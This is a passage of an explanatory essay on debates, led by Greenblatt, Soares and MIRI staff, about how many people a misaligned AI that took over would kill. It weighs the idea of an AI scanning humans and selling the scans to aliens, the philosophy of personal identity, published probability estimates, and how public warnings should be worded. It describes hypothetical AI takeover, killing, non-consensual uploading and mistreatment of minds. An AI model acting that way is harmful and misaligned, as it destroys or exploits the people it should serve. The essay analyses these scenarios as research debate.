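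The highest bidder also matters less for scans than for living people. A living population can have only one future, so a rich buyer who wants it left in peace can outbid one who wants it for a zoo. A scan can be copied, so its seller can accept both offers. Greenblatt's argument therefore works best if the AI responds to kind buyers before it scans anyone, and he thought it fairly plausible that an AI could make acausal trades by then.

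### Minds that nobody runs

A reader pointed out that an AI could keep human uploads paused until it had a reason to run them, such as meeting another AI that valued biological minds. The reader considered this effectively death, because the chance of meeting an alien AI that cared about humans was tiny and paused uploads take fewer resources than running ones. Greenblatt agreed that staying paused forever counts as death. But he thought running some uploads would take extremely few resources on a cosmic scale, so he expected that an AI that made uploads would run them if it had any motive to.

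Running the minds would take a negligible share of the resources of an AI with galaxies. Eight billion emulations using 20 watts each, about the power of a living brain, would consume energy equal to about 56 million tonnes of matter over a billion years, or about 35,000 times the weight of the scans. But a paperclipper would have little motive to run them. It doesn't enjoy having people around, and each year that it runs them makes them less like the people who lived on Earth. If buyers want pristine copies, the AI has a commercial reason to keep them paused. It might run them if it cared slightly about humans, or if someone were willing to pay for them to have decent lives in the meantime.

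If a stored mind counts as dead when nobody ever runs it again, two identical archives can differ in whether their minds are dead. Suppose the AI stores the archives on two probes, and one meets a buyer after 300 million years while the other drifts forever. The files stay in the same condition throughout the wait, so no examination could reveal which one held the dead. Cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope of reviving them, raises the same puzzle. Some of its supporters say that a person is dead only when nobody could recover the information in the brain, even with perfect technology. On that definition, the people on both probes remain alive as long as the files are readable. Most people would probably find that definition too generous when applied to the probe that never arrives.

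### Whether a sold scan is a survivor

In a reply to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that Greenblatt copied into the comments, Soares said that the ordinary concept of death becomes unreliable once an AI sells backups. The AI might sell more than one copy of the same person. A zoo might wait billions of years to wake that person, or its owners might alter the recorded mind first. He expected most ways of carrying out the sale to include a step that most people would call death, though he treated the subject as a tangent.

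Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, and the main positions give different answers. On the biological view, which Eric Olson defends, a person is a living human animal. A scan is not an animal, so on this view everyone in the archive died at takeover, and the beings who wake up in alien territory are new beings with their memories. A related view requires the same brain to continue, so a buyer might restore a person by repairing their preserved brain, but not by running a scan of it.

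On the psychological view, a person continues as long as memories, character and intentions carry on over time in the right way. John Locke proposed an early version based on memory. If the view is right, a scan accurate enough to reproduce these traits could carry a person through a gap of any length. Patients whose brains surgeons cool until all electrical activity stops go through a short gap of this kind, though they also keep the same brain. Other philosophers believe that personal identity is a further fact beyond any physical or psychological one, such as the presence of a soul. If so, even a perfect inspection of the archive couldn't settle whether its people had survived.

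In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that having one's brain replaced by a digital emulation is death, and about 27 percent towards the view that it is survival. The answer affects demand for stored minds, because a rescuer who thinks the scanned people have died would see nobody left to rescue. If aliens with an opinion on the question divided in the same proportions, only about a third of the potential rescuers would want the scans.

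Copying causes trouble for the psychological view. Suppose a woman called Ana dies at takeover, and two buyers each restore a copy of her. If both restored women are Ana, they must be the same person, but they live in different places and know different things, so they are two people. One response is that Ana survives only if she has a single successor. Then whether the woman in one buyer's territory is Ana depends on whether the seller also sold a copy a billion light years away, which nobody in that territory could find out. Bernard Williams objected to theories with this feature because he thought whether a person has survived shouldn't depend on what happens to someone else.

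David Lewis suggested instead that there were two people all along, who shared a body and a history until the copying. On this account, the number of people who had lived on Earth would depend on how many copies the seller later found buyers for. Derek Parfit rejected the assumption that identity is what people should care about. He argued that having two successors isn't like dying, because each is related to Ana just as a single survivor would be, so she has no reason to be upset that the copying worked twice.

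The table applies three of these positions to Soares's cases, assuming that the scans are accurate.

| What happens to the scan | A person is a living animal | A person continues through memory and character, with only one successor | Memory and character are what matters, however many successors there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several buyers each run a copy | The person died at takeover | Nobody who wakes up is the person | Each copy has what matters in survival |
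| A zoo restarts one copy billions of years later | The person died at takeover | The person survived | This is as good as survival, though the life may be a poor one |
| Someone distorts the mind before restarting it | The person died at takeover | It depends on how much remains | The less that remains, the less it is worth to the person |

Parfit's position seems the most useful here, because it lets Ana care about what each copy would go through without first deciding which one is her. Being sold still isn't a good outcome for her, because her life on Earth ended without her agreement and she may lose everyone she knew if the buyer took only a sample.

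An editor could distort Ana's mind one memory at a time until nothing of her remained, and no single change would obviously be the one that ended her life. Greenblatt counts a change as death if the person didn't give informed consent and the change makes them an extremely different person, for instance by giving them wildly different preferences. He also counts an upload made without consent as death, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection.

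Consent on reflection is a reasonable test when the person can be asked. A stored scan can't reflect, so the test has to wait until somebody runs the scan, and a seller who wanted the person's approval could have edited them to give it. The commenter described a less direct form of pressure, in which the AI lets people choose between dying, living in a shelter at some standard, and uploading to a life a thousand times better. Most might choose uploading, but the commenter thought this would be doubtful consent at best. Greenblatt conceded that uploads people would later endorse are a messy case, and said that counting them as deaths would make little difference to his numbers.

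Greenblatt's definition of extinction requires every human to be dead within 300 years of takeover, but a buyer at a border might not run the scans for hundreds of millions of years. If people whose scans are eventually run don't count as dead, nobody could tell after 300 years whether humanity had gone extinct. This probably doesn't affect his estimates much, since he expects an AI that made uploads and cared about them at all to run some of them much sooner.

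### Outcomes worse than death

A stored mind that nobody runs has no experiences, so a person who fears pain has little reason to prefer being erased to being left in storage. The danger begins when someone runs the mind. Greenblatt points out that takeover could lead to outcomes other than death that are similarly bad or worse. An AI might mistreat minds to extract payment, and an owner might be cruel or run experiments without caring how the minds feel.

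Whether being stored is better than being erased depends on the odds and on how bad the worst owners are. Suppose Ana values being restored by kind aliens at 1, never waking up at 0, and being owned by cruel aliens at −k. If she has a 1 percent chance of a kind buyer and a 0.1 percent chance of a cruel one, storage is better for her only if k is below 10. But an emulation needn't age, so a cruel owner could make her suffer for millions of years, and k might be far above 10. A kind owner could also give her millions of good years, making restoration more valuable. Nobody knows either probability, and being rescued by one buyer wouldn't undo a sale to a cruel one.

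Some people would fear being uploaded even if they were treated kindly. A reader of Greenblatt's post bet that a significant share of the population would find uploading and similar alternatives more frightening than death. The reader suggested that many religious people would rather die and trust that their souls will continue than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo.

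### The published estimates

Greenblatt has given the most estimates and has changed them several times. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill literally everyone. He later edited the comment to say perhaps 40 percent for killing more than half of all people and 20 percent for killing more than 99 percent. He didn't count an AI as killing people if it cryonically preserved everyone's brains and revived them later. In 2024, he put the chance of extinction under full misaligned AI control at 20 percent, and the chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something at least as bad at 50 percent.

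In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he started the estimate with an 85 percent chance that AIs in control would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from their own values or from trade. He gave a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that one exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs with much stronger motives and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at about 25 percent, and that it kills everyone at 15 percent. Active motives to kill add 4 points to the risk of extinction, and deaths during takeover bring the total to about 25 percent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so expected deaths come to about half of everyone alive.

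He became a little less optimistic in the comments. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of all people, or does something as bad to them, to perhaps 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. That second figure is up from 15 percent if it covers only industrial expansion, but unchanged if it covers every cause.

In the same comment, he gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade, causal or acausal, would lead them to spend that much, provided they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. When the commenter asked how much of the chance that AIs would care slightly came from trade and how much from their own values, he guessed 60 percent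 and 40 percent, but said he didn't know.

The chance that trade saves people is lower than 75 percent, because the AI must also care about acausal trade and nobody must outbid the kind buyers. If there is an even chance that the AI cares, and an 80 percent chance that nobody outbids the kind buyers if it does, the chance that trade leads to survival this way is 30 percent. If the AI's own values were independent of trade, the chance that at least one of the two motives is present would be about 55 percent. Greenblatt agreed with the commenter that they aren't independent. If humans on reflection wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both kind AIs and kind buyers. The combined chance would then be between 35 and 55 percent.

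The commenter's own estimate for trade was far lower: the chance that it would save people from something like death should be below 10 percent, and the commenter would have put it below 1 percent if not for the possibility of being wrong about the whole subject. For kindness, the commenter thought no one should claim more than 25 percent and personally went much lower. In the reply that Greenblatt copied, Soares thought Greenblatt was giving the sale of backups a probability of over 50 percent. He doubted that figure because the outcome seemed specific and narrow, but he didn't give a number of his own. Greenblatt's figures were mainly for AIs keeping humans alive, which Soares's summary of the trade argument left out.

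On the website of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, another reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. That included about 1 percent for preferences from training, 1 percent for acausal trade with humans in other branches of quantum mechanics, and a combined 5 to 10 percent for acausal trade with aliens and the expectation of meeting them. The reader thought the aliens would need a very specific kind of kindness, one that made them sad that humans no longer existed even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else.

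Another response to Greenblatt put expected deaths after takeover at about 89 percent, because many AIs might not calculate in terms of galaxies. An AI might run a physics experiment whose results overturn its whole picture of the world, and then try to kill everyone, even at great loss and risk to itself. Commercial reasoning would not protect people in that case.

Nobody in these exchanges gave a figure for causal trade alone. The closest estimate came from a MIRI staff member in a 2024 thread, who gave about a 50 percent chance that the AI would not store any human brain-states in the long term. If the AI did store them for trade, the staff member gave a below 1 percent chance that it would meet willing aliens and that the sale would lead to a flourishing human civilization. Even if the AI stored minds for trade in all the remaining cases, the overall chance would be below half a percent.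 This is not an estimate of how often a sale would happen, because a sale to a museum, or to a rescuer who revived a few thousand people, might not count as a flourishing civilization.

| Who | What has to be true first | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, in his post | Misaligned AIs take over | Everyone dies | 25% |
| Greenblatt, in his post | Misaligned AIs take over | Average share of people who die | 50% |
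| Greenblatt, in a comment | The AI cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for another outcome | Trade of either kind is enough reason to keep humans alive | 75% |
| Commenter on his post | Misaligned AIs take over | Trade saves people from something like death | Under 10%, possibly around 1% |
| Reader on Redwood's site | Misaligned AIs take over | Trade with aliens, causal or acausal, gives the AI a reason to keep humans | 5–10% |
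| MIRI staff member | The AI stores minds for trade | A sale leads to a flourishing human civilization | Under 1% |

These are guesses by people who have thought about the question for longer than most. Greenblatt called his post low-effort notes and said that moderate disagreements over the numbers shouldn't change what anyone does. Such disagreements matter more for what people say in public.

### Whether public warnings need a caveat

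MIRI's 2024 communications strategy called for telling policymakers bluntly that building misaligned AI smarter than humans will kill everyone, including their children, and rejected advice to soften this message. Greenblatt objected in the comments that literal extinction was less than 50 percent likely even after a takeover, and that Soares and Yudkowsky didn't seem committed to that claim themselves. He suggested that MIRI either say such systems will kill a high fraction of humanity, or argue more seriously that AIs would keep only some people's scans for aliens, rather than leaving people alive or quickly reviving everyone. If MIRI chose the second option, he thought it should mention the scans where there was room.

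Greenblatt thought it fair to say that an AI had killed everyone if it physically killed all humans, scanned some of them and sold the scans. His main complaint was about living survivors. A MIRI staff member on the other side of the debate similarly said that MIRI's people wouldn't be comfortable with the phrase "AI is going to kill everyone" if they thought an AI was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive.

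Both sides also agreed that confident language needs a high probability behind it. Greenblatt said that anyone who put the chance of literal extinction after takeover above 75 percent could reasonably say that everyone would die. The staff member wouldn't speak so confidently if there were even a 10 percent chance that humanity got a small future on an asteroid, in an alien zoo or around a star. If MIRI came to expect that humans would survive while an AI took the rest of the universe, the staff member wanted it to change its message, even to a less punchy one. The dispute is mostly about the probabilities. Greenblatt doubted that MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 75 percent, while the staff member thought they would put the chance of a small future for humanity below 10 percent.

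MIRI's communications manager gave a more practical reason for leaving out the aliens. Longer documents might cover them, but she didn't expect audiences to find the idea reassuring, and she didn't want to use up "weirdness points" (an audience's limited patience for strange ideas) on it. A critic replied that MIRI's strategy rejected this kind of advice about saving up credibility. MIRI's side also said that time with a policymaker is short, and that few would think the possibility of being simulated as pets makes extinction a smaller issue.

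Greenblatt agreed that a speaker can simplify if doing so gives listeners more true beliefs and those who ask for more detail don't feel misled by what was left out. The critic thought this standard too weak, because a clever speaker could meet it while choosing only the facts that lead to the desired conclusion. This worry is fair for public campaigns in general but applies weakly to the sale of scans, which few listeners would count as good news. Kaj Sotala suggested that most people would treat scans that might suffer arbitrary cruelty as equivalent to everyone dying, or worse. Oliver Habryka thought the difference mattered a good deal if humans might instead get a solar system or two and decent lives. The two positions are compatible, since Habryka was describing something much closer to ordinary survival than the mistreated scans Sotala had in mind.

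Soares had defended the omission under *But why would the AI kill us?* the year before. He thought exotic afterlives, including restoration by aliens, were at least plausible, but had felt no need to mention them. He argued that most people profess to believe in an afterlife yet still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a caveat about heaven. He accepted that it would be wrong to say humanity will die if he meant that it would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. In his later reply to Greenblatt, he still didn't think the sale of backups merited a caveat in a basic warning, though he was happy to acknowledge the possibility and to say that some people think it likely.

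The comparison with heaven is only partly convincing. A listener who believes in heaven can add that caveat unprompted, but hardly anyone hearing a warning about AI has considered being sold to aliens. It is easier to defend leaving out this possibility because the chance is small and everyone would die first. A speaker who put the chance of a good restoration at 30 percent couldn't rely on that defence.

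Christiano and Carl Shulman had pressed Soares on the larger claim in the same thread. Christiano thought the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths was about 50 percent, not 99 percent, and that Soares's post did a poor job of explaining why it was closer to 50 percent than to 1 percent. Shulman compared the claim that everyone will almost certainly die to a climate activist saying that missing the next emissions target will soon kill 100 percent of humans. He also wanted Soares to check a claim so useful for persuading people as carefully as he would check an inconvenient one. Soares replied that his post was only meant to explain why an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them, and that whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate question.
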